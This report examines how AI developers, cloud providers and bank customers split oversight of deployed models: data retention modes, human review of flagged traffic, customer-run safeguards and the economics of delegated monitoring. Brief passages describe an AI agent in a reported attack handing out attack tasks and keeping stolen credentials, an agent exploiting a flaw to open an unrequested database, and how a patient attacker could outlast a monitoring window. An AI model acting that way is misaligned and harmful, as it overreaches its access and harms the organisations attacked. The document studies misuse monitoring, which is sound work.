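# Direct review versus delegated oversight of AI deployment partners

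## Who the partners are and what overseeing them involves

Companies that train AI models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, sell much of their product through other firms. A bank that wants an assistant for its customers may rent a model from the cloud provider that already runs its computers, or buy a finished product from a banking software company. The *developer* is the company that trains the model and sets the terms on which others may use it. A *deployment partner* is an organisation that puts the model to use, for itself or for its customers. The developer's terms forbid fraud, for instance, and someone has to check whether partners follow them.

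Under *direct review*, the developer or a public body such as a bank regulator itself examines how the partner uses the AI and decides how to respond. Under *delegated oversight*, it relies on an examination by the partner's own staff or by an *intermediary*, a third party such as a cloud provider or an auditor.

### From the developer to the bank

The online bank bunq runs a support assistant, Finn, which can translate the bank's app into 38 languages and interpret customers' calls as they speak. According to *How bunq handles 97% of support with Amazon Bedrock*, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) article that HKU SPACE republished, bunq reaches Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service that offers models from many developers through one connection. Anthropic trains the models, AWS hosts and delivers them, and bunq builds the assistant on them and offers it to customers.

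The chain can be longer. FIS, which supplies software to banks, is building Claude-powered agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks. Anthropic's engineers are helping to design the first, which deals with financial crime, and FIS's own product and compliance teams will build others, according to FX News Group's *FIS collaborates with Anthropic to bring agentic AI to banking*. A bank that buys one of these agents has FIS, an *integrator*, between itself and Anthropic, the developer.

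A *reseller* changes the arrangement less. US government bodies can order Claude through Carahsoft, but the contract that governs their use, the *Commercial Terms of Service*, is with Anthropic. The same contract lets them build Claude into products for their own customers, so there may be several agreements between Anthropic and the end user.

PYMNTS reported in *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic's Claude to Work* that Anthropic disclosed more than 11,900 such customers in the prospectus for its stock market listing, counting only those that had each brought in $100,000 or more over the twelve months to 30 September 2026, and that it says the ten largest banks in the Fortune 500 are among its customers.

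### Five jobs

If a bank runs its customer assistant on Claude Fable 5.1, one of Anthropic's most capable models, through Amazon Bedrock, overseeing the bank takes five different jobs. The first is setting the rules, a job Anthropic keeps. AWS's page of licence terms, *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, lists the Claude models as sold by Anthropic, and a customer who uses one accepts Anthropic's terms even though the service runs on AWS. AWS also has its own use policy, and the bank will add narrower rules, such as allowing the assistant to answer account queries but not to waive fees. Rules also have to apply to customers' own users. In its terms for customers on Google's cloud, Anthropic (2024) required them to make reasonable efforts to hold their users to its use policy and to cooperate with its reasonable requests for information.

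AWS monitors the use of Fable 5.1 on Amazon Bedrock. It keeps all traffic to and from the model for up to 30 days so that software can search it for abuse, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* as the page stood in November 2026, though some customers qualify for a temporary exemption. AWS does not share this traffic with Anthropic. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, customers had to allow such sharing, as InfoQ reported in *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the traffic that its classifiers, programs that sort text by type of harm, have flagged. A *flag* is an automated signal that a pattern of use may be misuse. A bank that runs two assistants on two developers' models through one cloud account can therefore be monitored in two different ways.

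The developer may see little of a deployment directly. Under those 2024 terms for Google's cloud, Anthropic received usage data, such as the volume of a customer's traffic, but none of the content. The bank can see who its customer is, what he did with his account last week, and whether he is on the phone to the fraud desk now, which neither company can see.

Judging flagged cases is a separate job because a flag alone rarely shows whether a customer is misusing the assistant. Someone who asks in detail how card fraud works may be a thief or a victim of fraud. A person has to decide which, and if anyone reviews flagged Fable 5.1 traffic, that person works for AWS. According to AWS's documentation, some model providers make human review by Amazon a condition of access to their models. A developer can therefore delegate the judging and still require that it be done.

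The next step is to act on the judgment with a warning, restriction or suspension. AWS may email the bank with questions about its use, and it may suspend access to a model or to all of Bedrock if the bank breaks the terms or fails to reply. Suspension switches the assistant off for every customer of the bank, including those who did nothing wrong. The bank can lock out one account holder or disable one function, so it is better placed to make small corrections, which leaves AWS with the large ones.

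Last, someone answers for failures. AWS holds the bank responsible for the model's inputs and outputs, including whatever the bank's customers type. American bank regulators also hold the bank responsible. The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, issued in 2023 with two other agencies, says that using third parties "does not diminish" a bank's responsibility to operate soundly and within the law. The agencies proposed a lighter replacement in September 2026. Banks would still be liable for what their service providers do in regulated banking work, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Comments were open until 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance to December 16* (2026). The 2023 text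 stays in force until the agencies adopt a final version.

Responsibility is harder to assign when there is an integrator in the chain. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, suppliers of AI agents tell customers they cannot promise how an agent will behave, because they do not own the model, cannot negotiate the developer's terms and learn of changes when everyone else does. Suppliers once said much the same about cloud outages, and customers answered that a supplier is responsible for the subcontractors it picks. The commentary considers the new case harder because a retuned model does not stop the service, as a cloud failure does, but may change which complaints the agent settles with a credit. It recommends that suppliers make narrower promises about the model's behaviour and firm ones about what they control, such as what the agent has permission to do and what record it leaves.

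Each job in an arrangement therefore has to be classed as direct or delegated before the arrangement as a whole can be. From Anthropic's perspective, oversight in the bank's case is partly direct and partly delegated.

| Job | Who does it | From the developer's side |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the rules | Anthropic, with additions by AWS and the bank | Direct |
| Seeing the use | AWS | Delegated |
| Judging flagged cases | AWS staff | Delegated |
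| Acting | AWS towards the bank, the bank towards its customers | Delegated |
| Answering for failures | The bank, by contract and under bank supervision | Placed on the partner |

AWS could instead do the monitoring and forward only the flagged cases for Anthropic's staff to judge, or Anthropic could judge cases and leave every sanction to AWS.

### Who could do the overseeing

The developer knows the model best, including how people trick it, but knows little about the bank. In *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Wang (2026) argues that a developer does not always know a customer's contractual obligations or internal chain of approval, and does not bear the full loss when an action turns out badly. Wang calls the danger "authority without consequence". He would leave developers strong powers over the release of dangerous capabilities and give the final say over concrete business actions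 to the organisation that takes them. He writes from a company and recommends a control scheme of his own design, which is a reason to read his comparison of the options with some care. His argument is persuasive for harm to the bank, such as a refund issued in error, but much weaker for harm to strangers. If a customer uses the assistant to draft messages that defraud people at other banks, the first bank may lose almost nothing, so it has no special claim to the final say under this argument.

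A cloud provider has the bank's traffic on its own machines, so it can inspect that traffic without the bank's help. It can also cut the bank off. But it earns money from the bank, which may affect how closely it inspects the traffic.

An outside auditor periodically inspects records and controls and writes a report on which others rely. The 2023 guidance suggests that banks read such reports on their suppliers, along with certifications, and consider whether the scope covers the activity in question. A clean report on data security, for example, would not show Anthropic whether the assistant had been helping fraudsters. An auditor can do some of the observing and judging, but it cannot suspend anyone, and whoever commissioned it has to do the rest.

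On 4 November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of generative and agentic AI, which it calls "super intelligence". Examiners are to consider, among many other things, who monitors a system and who is accountable for it. These may be different people. The framework imposes no new requirements, according to the National Law Review article *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"*. Examiners scrutinize a system more closely when its possible consequences are greater. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start payments could be a greater risk than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

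The OCC examines the bank, but the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), in *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"*, advises model providers and integrators to take note as well, because customers may measure their contracts against what banks need to show examiners. The OCC also has different concerns from a developer's. It wants a bank to be sound and obey the law, so it could be satisfied with one whose assistant breaches Anthropic's use policy every day.

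The remaining form of delegated oversight is *self-review*, in which the partner examines its own use. Some self-review happens under any arrangement, and some is a legal duty. Wang notes that the European Union's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign human oversight, monitor the system and keep logs. Self-review has advantages because the bank's compliance staff know the customers, can read the conversations without sending them to another company, and can ask a colleague what a strange request was about.

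A partner's own reviewers may have a reason not to report what they find. Suppose a bank's reviewers discover that customers have for months been getting the assistant to write convincing scam emails. If the bank reports this, it may lose the assistant and some revenue, and face an awkward meeting with its regulator. The people who decide whether to report it work for the bank. A third party may be lazy or have its own reasons for silence, but the finding is not about its own organisation. An internal audit department separate from the team running the assistant reduces the conflict of interest but does not remove it, since both answer to the same board.

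### The bank as agent

In the economics of contracts, the *principal* wants the work done well, the *agent* does it, and a *manager* supervises the agent on the principal's behalf. In the example, Anthropic is the principal, the bank is the agent and AWS is the manager. The work is using the model carefully, which means screening customers, limiting what the assistant will do and following up on odd conversations. In self-review, either there is no manager or the agent fills that role.

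This kind of care takes staff time and turns away some business, and a careful bank and a careless one can look alike from outside for a long time. This creates *moral hazard*, the temptation for an agent to take less care than it agreed to because nobody can observe the care. Even an honest bank can give in to it, as when a manager with a tight budget moves two people from reviewing conversations to launching a new product.

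*Monitoring cost* is whatever the principal spends or gives up to observe the agent. If Anthropic could watch everything without that cost, the problem would largely disappear, because the contract could name a penalty for each lapse. PYMNTS reported that Barclays has Claude process about 120,000 client emails a day. Reviewing each one for a minute would take 2,000 hours, or a day's work for 250 people, at just one bank. This is why oversight uses classifiers and flags, and why a manager who already holds the traffic is appealing.

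Adding a manager does not remove moral hazard, though. Anthropic cannot easily see how carefully AWS's reviewers read, so AWS is also an agent that may be tempted to put in less effort. Where no court could enforce the care that either party promised, they have to rely on what economists call a relational contract, an agreement that both sides keep because they value the future relationship.

The roles also depend on whose goals are in question, so a bank that is overseen in Anthropic's arrangement can be the overseer in the OCC's. Bank regulators expect a bank to assess and monitor its suppliers, which makes the OCC the principal, the bank the manager, and AWS or FIS the agent. According to the National Law Review's *Banking Agencies Propose to Replace the 2023 Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), under the September 2026 proposal a supplier's use of subcontractors would not by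 itself oblige the bank to oversee them directly, and the bank would rely on the supplier's own programme for managing its vendors. A bank that bought an AI agent from FIS would then oversee FIS, and FIS would oversee Anthropic.

Principal-agent theory was developed for relationships between people and firms like the ones in this report. The agent here is the partner organisation, a company that has money to lose, signs contracts courts can enforce, and wants to keep its access to the model. Some writers on AI safety instead treat the model as the agent and disagree about whether any contract could bind a very capable one, but that problem does not arise here. The theory fits the developer less well, because a textbook principal wants only good work, while a developer also earns revenue from the partner's use, even careless use, and so has a reason not to scrutinise it too closely.

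## Dividing review among developer, cloud provider and customer

At the start of the period from June to November 2026, nobody read suspicious traffic to Anthropic's most capable models on Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic then took on the job, followed by AWS and, for some customers, the customer's own security staff. Throughout this period, Anthropic set the main rules and the customer answered for failures. The other responsibilities shifted, and each shift changed what Anthropic could learn about a partner such as the bank.

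At the start of June, no person read the bank's traffic. On 3 June, AWS described its monitoring as fully automated. Its software classified the traffic and looked for recurring behaviour. AWS might pass statistics from the classifiers to a model's developer, but it did not store or share the content. Customers knew this as *zero data retention*, a promise that the provider does not keep a customer's prompts and model responses after processing them.

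### June: Anthropic reads the traffic

When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, it introduced requirements for human review and for 30 days' retention of inputs and outputs, as AWS told customers in its launch post.

Bedrock enforces such conditions through a setting called the data retention mode. The bank chooses a mode for its whole account or for a single project, and each model runs only under certain modes. According to AWS's *Data retention*, as of 16 June, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ran only under `provider_data_share`. A bank with its account set to `none` could not use either model. If the bank switched to `provider_data_share`, Bedrock sent its prompts and the models' outputs outside what AWS calls its "data and security boundary" to Anthropic, which could keep them for up to 30 days.

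Agreeing to this did not expose the rest of the bank's traffic. The mode recorded what the bank allowed, but each model's requirements determined what happened to the data. In an example from AWS, Fable 5's safety classifier declines a request and the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Opus 4.8's rules apply to that answer, so Anthropic does not receive it.

The stricter rules still apply only to Anthropic's top tier of models, which it calls Covered Models. These carry extra rules on retention, safety review and access wherever a customer buys them, as AWS (2026) explained when Fable 5.1 came out. Claude Opus 5, which is outside that tier, had zero data retention by default when it came to Bedrock in July, according to AWS (2026). A bank could therefore avoid the extra rules by using a less capable model, and it might lose little by doing so for an assistant that answers account queries.

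The June arrangement was close to direct review. Anthropic held the content and looked for patterns in it, and its staff could read what the software flagged. AWS still ran the service and could suspend a customer, but Anthropic could also get a model switched off. InfoQ reported that on 12 June Anthropic asked AWS to revoke everyone's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a US export control directive. This shows that a developer can withdraw its model from a cloud service that someone else operates. It is little evidence of how Anthropic would treat a careless partner, because no customer had done anything wrong.

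Fable 5 returned to Bedrock on 1 July, according to *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), one of several hands-on tests by the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod. The data-sharing condition still applied on 5 July, when Classmethod had to turn on `provider_data_share` to call the model, according to its *I Found That Claude Fable 5 Can Now Be Called via Bedrock* (2026).

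### Why Anthropic wanted the data and customers did not want to give it

Suppose a thief steals the bank's access key and uses Fable 5 to plan a break-in at another company. In three separate requests, the thief asks for a list of the company's public servers, the meaning of an error message, and help tidying a script. The bank's own engineers ask for such things all day, so software that checks each request and then discards it has no reason to flag any of them. Software that can review two weeks of requests may detect that the three are related, or that the bank's key is suddenly being used at night from an unfamiliar place.

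Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains the June policy by saying that the company had seen misuse involving stolen customer credentials and arguing that the most sophisticated misuse spreads over many tasks, sessions and accounts. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026), Anthropic's September threat intelligence report describes an operation aimed at roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. The same monitoring could also catch an agent that goes beyond its instructions, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into a database its user never asked it to open.

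This is a good argument for keeping data for a while, but it does not establish how long. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic argued for storage over "a meaningful period of time" and never claimed that the task needs 30 days. Ten days of data might be enough to catch most careless attackers, but a patient one could spread the work over two months.

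Many customers accepted the security argument but still could not use the models. Anthropic had become another company with access to their data, so a regulated firm had to notify its own customers, amend contracts and check its legal basis for every use. A German practitioner called the change a deal breaker. InfoQ quoted a healthcare user who could not lawfully share patient data without a specific type of agreement. The user's organisation had chosen Bedrock because it had such an agreement with AWS, and it did not know whether Anthropic would sign one too.

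Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, made the broadest complaint in Securosis' *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock*. Bedrock had been useful to companies because it stood between them and the developers, and in his view AWS had now become a mere conduit to Anthropic. He also objected that the setting went live in the same minute as the models, with no notice to the security teams who might have wanted to block it. Another objection was that Anthropic, as an American company, has to answer American legal requests. This is a weaker reason to prefer AWS, which is American too, and is really an objection to anyone keeping the data.

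Some customers objected to a new company holding their data. Others could not let any outsider read it, because rules restrict who may see privileged legal material, non-public financial information or drug-safety reports. Moving the review from Anthropic to AWS would help the first group much more than the second.

### By September: AWS reads the traffic

AWS made that move between 5 July and 1 September. Its launch post for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, says that the model requires a new mode, `aws_review`, under which AWS keeps prompts and outputs for review by Amazon personnel. The consultancy Classmethod confirmed the requirement in a test the next day (*Claude Fable 5.1 Is Now Available on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). The 23 October version of AWS's *Data retention* puts the original Fable 5 under the same mode, but that model may have switched at the same time as the launch or some weeks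 later.

Under `aws_review`, Anthropic no longer receives any of the content. AWS's pages differ on how much its staff may read. The 23 November version of AWS's *Data retention* allows review of any request to a Fable model. AWS's page on abuse detection, from earlier the same month, mentions human review only for traffic that classifiers have flagged. Both pages can be accurate if customers grant AWS a wider permission than it normally uses, but the bank's lawyers would have to plan for the wider permission.

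A bank that agreed in June to share its traffic with Anthropic does not have to change anything. Its old setting still gives it access to the Fable models, and AWS now treats the traffic as if the bank had chosen `aws_review`. AWS still recommends switching, because the old setting grants a permission that AWS does not use. A bank that objects to any human review can forbid both modes across its organisation, but it then loses access to the Fable models.

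Anthropic could still require that a person review flagged traffic, but it could no longer read a suspicious conversation from Bedrock or compare it with one from a customer outside Bedrock. This loss matters most for patterns that are visible only across customers. AWS's documentation doesn't describe any check by Anthropic on how well the reviewers do their work.

After the change, the bank no longer had to approve a new company, because it already trusted AWS with its data. The change did not help a law firm whose duties to clients prevent it from showing their documents to AWS staff.

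### November: the customer reads the traffic

Anthropic announced *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* (EFS) for such customers on 1 September, the day it released Fable 5.1. The customer stores the data, software scans it, and the customer's staff read whatever it flags. The public beta opened on 23 November, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026).

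Commercial pressure played a part. Metz reports in Bloomberg's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic had predicted in June that its retention policy would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. OpenAI announced its own zero data retention in August, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, and Anthropic announced EFS less than a month later. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Its June policy stayed in place for non-enterprise subscribers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

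That difference in treatment could simply reflect bargaining power. There is also a reasonable safety argument for it, since a large bank, unlike an individual subscriber, has a security team that can judge a flagged case. More than 100 customers helped with the design, including every American bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. Help Net Security describes them as a self-selected group of large buyers, and they would naturally favour a design that left the review of flagged cases to them.

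The period between announcement and launch is harder to defend on safety grounds. Anthropic promised eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until EFS was ready, which would be through 31 December according to AWS's early November documentation. Checks on individual requests continued, but nobody was storing these customers' traffic, which Anthropic had said in June it needed to detect the most sophisticated misuse. The customers included companies whose credentials would be most attractive to thieves. Either Anthropic thought the added risk over a few months was small, or it accepted the risk to keep the customers.

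If the bank moves its Fable 5.1 assistant to EFS on Bedrock, it first sets up storage in its own AWS account, with its own encryption keys, access rules and audit log. Prompts and responses go into that storage, and AWS deletes its temporary copies. Software then examines a rolling window of the traffic for signs of serious misuse. Anthropic's examples are attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and signs of stolen credentials. The list omits scam emails, which the bank's customers are much more likely to attempt.

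When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a *Safety Case*, a record that the bank's security team can collect from the bank's storage or feed into its existing alert system. The record lists the harm category, the case status and the IDs of the transcripts concerned, according to Abdullahi in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*. It contains no prompts or responses, and someone at the bank then has to find out what happened.

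On Bedrock and Claude on Google Cloud, the cloud provider operates the safeguards and the data stays in its environment, according to Help Net Security. Metz adds that the provider runs software that Anthropic wrote. Engadget and a bank quoted in Anthropic's announcement both describe Anthropic as running the checks, which is wrong, or at least incomplete, for these two services. Anthropic presumably does run them on Claude Platform, its own service. Customers could easily confuse the two arrangements, because AWS also sells access to Anthropic's service under the name Claude Platform on AWS.

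Exame reports from Anthropic's documentation that the bank's staff cannot open the stored records directly, because the software saves them in a protected format. This applies even though the records sit in the bank's account under the bank's keys. They may include the model's reasoning as well as prompts and responses. Exame does not explain the restriction, but Anthropic may want to keep the model's reasoning from competitors or prevent a dishonest employee from tampering with the records.

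This does not fit easily with Abdullahi's account, in which the security team reviews the flagged transcripts. The bank could look up the identification numbers if it keeps its own logs with the same numbers. Neither account covers what a customer without such logs would do.

In September, it appeared that only the customer would receive flags. According to the November accounts, Anthropic also gets an alert but cannot open the related data. Abdullahi calls what Anthropic receives monitoring metadata. On Bedrock, the alert has to leave AWS to reach Anthropic, so the data that stays inside AWS's environment must be the conversations.

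According to Abdullahi, the customer must report back within seven calendar days on Claude Platform, though the terms on Bedrock may differ. This duty makes EFS more than self-review, because Anthropic knows that a case exists and can notice if the bank never answers. Anthropic cannot easily tell whether the answer is true. If the bank closes a case as a false alarm, Anthropic has only a category of harm and some numbers to check that answer against.

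Whether a customer has a conflict of interest in reviewing its own use depends on who is suspected. If a thief is using a bank's stolen key, the bank wants to catch him as much as Anthropic does, and its staff will quickly recognise that no colleague sent the requests. But the bank does have a conflict of interest when its own product team has ignored warnings about a profitable feature.

The accounts of EFS describe no new party with the power to suspend customers. Anthropic's use policy and the immediate checks on each request still apply, according to Exame. AWS could already suspend customers, so the decision would probably still fall to AWS on Bedrock and to Anthropic on its own platform. Neither could read the conversations first, so they would have to decide based on an alert, a report from the customer or the absence of such a report.

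The table below shows which party now does each job for the bank on Bedrock. Monitoring use takes up two rows because, under EFS, one party stores the traffic and another scans it.

| Job | Before 9 June | From 9 June | By 1 September | EFS, from 23 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the main rules | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Storing the traffic | Nobody | Anthropic | AWS | The bank |
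| Scanning it | AWS | Anthropic | AWS | AWS, with Anthropic's software |
| Reading a flagged case | Nobody | Anthropic | AWS | The bank |
| Suspending access | AWS | AWS, or Anthropic through AWS | AWS | Probably AWS |
| Answering for failures | The bank | The bank | The bank | The bank |

On Claude Platform, EFS covers requests through the Messages API, the ordinary way for a program to send prompts to a model. It does not cover uploaded files, the results of batch jobs, the containers in which Claude runs code, or sessions of Anthropic's managed agents. These gaps matter because agents that run code are among the uses that worry Anthropic most, and a company could wrongly assume that EFS protects that traffic.

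Participation can also vary by customer. In the September announcement, customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review were separate options, and a customer could enable only those it needed. Anthropic doesn't charge for any of them, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage and has to find staff to handle cases.

### How OpenAI and Microsoft divide the work

OpenAI faced the same objections from customers and kept more of the final decision for itself. Under its Private Safety Processing, OpenAI learns only the category and severity of suspected misuse, but it can still enforce its rules. In the bank's case, it might learn that there had been a severe cyber incident and would then have to choose between a warning, a restriction and a suspension.

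The advantage over EFS is that the bank cannot delay or soften the outcome by how it describes the incident. But OpenAI learns very little from a category and a severity rating. Banks regularly hire people to attack their systems to find weaknesses, and these tests could produce the same rating as a criminal attack. OpenAI would have to either ask the bank for an explanation, and so depend on its honesty much as Anthropic does, or risk suspending a customer for responsible behaviour.

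The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models come with a new enterprise data* describes the policy OpenAI introduced in August as similar to Anthropic's. According to Metz, by late November OpenAI was offering zero data retention to eligible customers of its most advanced models and running an early test of what it calls private inference, which would hide prompts and responses from OpenAI even while its technology processed them. Any search for misuse would have to happen inside that hidden processing, and OpenAI would rely entirely on the signal it produced.

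OpenAI's models on Bedrock are subject to AWS's rules. AWS's early November documentation does not mention human review for them, and eligible customers can ask AWS not to retain any data. A bank could therefore use the same developer's models through two suppliers and have different reviewers for each.

Microsoft's approach on Azure, its cloud service, resembles AWS's. Microsoft reviews the traffic itself, with software and in some cases with its own staff, and exempts some customers from human review. It warns that detection may be less accurate without that review. The warning is somewhat credible because Microsoft would presumably rather tell customers that the exemption doesn't reduce safety, but Microsoft doesn't estimate how much accuracy would fall.

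In its announcement of EFS, Anthropic agrees that human review of flags is useful for confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms. EFS keeps the human reviewer but has the customer employ them, so Microsoft's warning only partly applies. The bank's reviewer knows what each of the bank's engineers is working on, so they should be better at clearing false alarms. But a reviewer at Anthropic or AWS will have seen attacks on many other companies and may recognise a technique that is new to the bank's reviewer.

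No published data yet appear to compare detection rates under these arrangements. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claims that EFS gives customers the same privacy as zero data retention while remaining "state-of-the-art at preventing adversarial use". The privacy claim is fair for Anthropic's own access to the content. It is less accurate for the data as a whole, because the customer's storage now holds 30 days of conversations, which a court could order disclosed or an intruder could try to steal. The announcement gives no detection rates to support the claim about misuse. Testing that claim would require running a set of known attacks under both EFS and the June arrangement, then counting how many attacks each caught and how many innocent customers each flagged.

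## Working out what direct review costs

In 2026 Anthropic itself reviewed Fable traffic on Bedrock for less than three months before AWS took over. Pay for the people who read flagged cases is the easiest cost to budget for, but a developer may lose more from partners who refuse the review.

### Time, delay and lost customers

Reviewers' time depends more on how often the software flags innocent use than on how much misuse there is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bank's customers have a million conversations with its assistant each month and that 100 of these are attempts at fraud. Software that catches 90% of the attempts and wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations would produce 90 correct flags and 9,999 false alarms. At ten minutes a case, reviewing them would take about 1,680 hours a month, enough work for ten or eleven people, and over 99% of that time would be spent on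 innocent customers' conversations. Halving the rate of false alarms would reduce the number of reviewers needed by nearly half.

Expertise in the partner's field costs money too. Anthropic could hire former bankers to judge the bank's flagged cases, but it would also need doctors for cases from hospitals and lawyers for cases from law firms.

Delay is mostly a cost to the partner. If the bank has to wait a month for Anthropic to approve a new function, it loses a month's profit from that function. If the function helps staff spot stolen cards, customers also go without that protection for the month.

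Some partners will refuse direct review, as the health and finance firms that could not share data with Anthropic did in June. Anthropic can infer little from a refusal about how careful a partner is, since a hospital may refuse because it obeys privacy law, and a careless firm may refuse because it has something to hide. Either may move to a developer that reviews its partners less closely. Anthropic then loses the revenue, and any misuse continues elsewhere.

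These costs can use up everything the relationship is worth. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) study a buyer who pays an AI provider and worries that it is secretly using a cheaper model. In one example, good work is worth 2 to the buyer and costs the provider 1, but the buyer must spend 1 on inspection to be sure of getting it, which leaves the buyer with nothing after paying the provider. The AI company is the party being inspected in their model, so their results apply to deployment partners only by analogy.

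The buyer can also spend less by checking a cheap signal first and paying for a proper evaluation only when the signal justifies it, much as a reviewer reads only flagged conversations. In a test on real question-answering data, with assumed values for good answers, the cheap signal was the length of the answer and the expensive one was a human judgment. Under the best contract, only short answers went to a human, and the buyer was 14% better off than under the best contract without this option.

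The most suspicious cases were not always the best ones to inspect. In a second test, on software repairs, the best policy when inspection was cheap was to recheck work that had passed every initial check. As inspection became more expensive, it was better to recheck work that had failed every check, and eventually to inspect nothing. A developer that can review cheaply might therefore sometimes examine partners whose records look spotless.

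### One check instead of many

If the bank also uses models from OpenAI and Google, three developers may each study its customers, its fraud controls and the rules it works under. Lenders face the same problem of duplicated work, and *Financial Intermediation and Delegated Monitoring* (Diamond, 1984) explains banks as a solution to it.

Diamond (1996) gives an example in *Financial Intermediation as Delegated Monitoring*. A business borrows $1 million from 10,000 investors who have $100 each. Only the owner sees what the business earns, so he can understate it and keep the difference. Finding out the truth costs an investor $200. No investor would spend that to protect $100, and if all of them did, they would spend $2 million, twice the loan. The investors do better to lend through one banker, who spends the $200 once.

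The banker may also shirk, or agree with the borrower to report low earnings. Diamond's condition for delegation to pay, for each borrower, is

K + D ≤ min[S, mK]

where K is the cost of one check, D is the cost of keeping the banker honest, m is the number of lenders, and S is what the lenders and borrower would lose if nobody checked. In the example S is $200,000, because investors who cannot check have to shut down any business that pays too little, including the one in five that had an honest bad year. Delegation therefore has to beat two alternatives, everyone checking and nobody checking.

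If m developers all use the same n partners and each check costs K, direct review costs mnK. An intermediary checks each partner once, which costs nK, and keeping the intermediary honest costs another D per partner. Delegation is therefore cheaper if D is less than (m − 1)K. Suppose three developers share 100 partners and a check costs $20,000. Direct review costs $6 million and the intermediary's checks cost $2 million, so delegation is cheaper if keeping the intermediary honest costs less than $40,000 per partner.

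This saving is much smaller for AI than for lending. Diamond's borrower has 10,000 lenders, while a bank may use only one to three developers. With one developer, (m − 1)K is zero, so there is no repeated work to save. AWS's main advantage over Anthropic is that its K may be lower, because it already has the traffic.

The developers' checks also overlap only in part. If $12,000 of each $20,000 check is spent on learning about the bank and $8,000 on reading its traffic to one developer's model, the intermediary does the first part once and the second three times. That costs $36,000 per partner, or $3.6 million in all, so delegation saves money only if keeping the intermediary honest costs less than $24,000 per partner. Some repetition is also useful. If three developers each have an independent 50% chance of noticing that the bank never screens its customers, the chance that they all miss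 it is 12.5%, compared with 50% for a single intermediary of the same skill.

In Diamond's model, a debt contract keeps the banker honest. She promises investors a fixed sum and loses the bank if she pays less, so they only need to know whether she has paid them and never have to judge her work. With a single loan this would not help, because the bank would fail whenever the borrower did, which is 20% of the time. With two independent loans, a good one can cover a bad one, so the bank would fail only if both went bad, which happens 4% of the time. With very many independent loans, it would almost never fail.

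The banker also needs enough profit at stake to make checking worthwhile. With two loans, this profit is about $61,000 per loan, while each check costs $200. Checking can therefore be a tiny part of the cost of delegation. The profit needed per loan shrinks towards zero as the number of loans grows, so Diamond's argument favours large intermediaries with many different borrowers.

The argument transfers badly to AI in one important respect, because AI oversight has no equivalent of repayment. An investor who isn't repaid knows that something has gone wrong, but Anthropic can't see the frauds that AWS's reviewers missed. A year without reports could mean that the reviewers were careful or that they did nothing. To find out, Anthropic would have to re-examine a sample of their decisions, which adds to D.

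Diamond's argument also depends on the loans failing independently, and he acknowledges that in practice their failures are correlated. *Financial Intermediaries and Financial Crises* (Diamond, 2022) describes how American house prices fell together in 2008–09, the correlation between mortgage defaults rose sharply, and pools of loans that investors had thought safe turned out to be much riskier.

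AI deployments could also fail together simply because many of them use the same model and misuse classifiers. Suppose each of 100 partners has a 2% chance of a serious failure in a year. If the failures are independent, the chance of ten or more is below one in 10,000, so ten failures would be strong evidence that the intermediary had been careless. If the failures all come from one trick that defeats the model everywhere, there is a 2% chance that all 100 fail at once, however carefully the intermediary worked. Punishing it for that would be unfair and would not make it more careful.

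Diamond advises banks to hedge or avoid risks that their monitoring cannot reduce, such as changes in general interest rates. An equivalent contract for AWS would penalise it for missing signs of misuse in the traffic but leave Anthropic responsible for flaws in Claude. Someone would then have to decide whether missed signs of misuse or a flaw in Claude caused each failure, and both companies would have an interest in the answer.

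### How often to review

Nobody can review everything, so whoever does the reviewing has to decide how often to look. Suppose the bank could save an amount g each year by not screening its customers. The reviewer examines the bank in a given year with probability q, a review uncovers the carelessness with probability d, and the bank then suffers a penalty F. A careless bank gains g and expects to lose q × d × F. Care is at least as profitable if

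q × d × F ≥ g.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bank saves $100,000 by being careless and a review uncovers carelessness half the time. If the penalty is $1 million, the annual probability of a review has to be at least 20%, or about one review every five years, for the expected penalty to match the saving. If the penalty can't exceed $400,000, the required probability rises to 50%. With a limit of $150,000, even a review every year leaves an expected penalty of only $75,000, which is less than the bank saves. The reviewer would have to look more than once a year or get better at finding problems.

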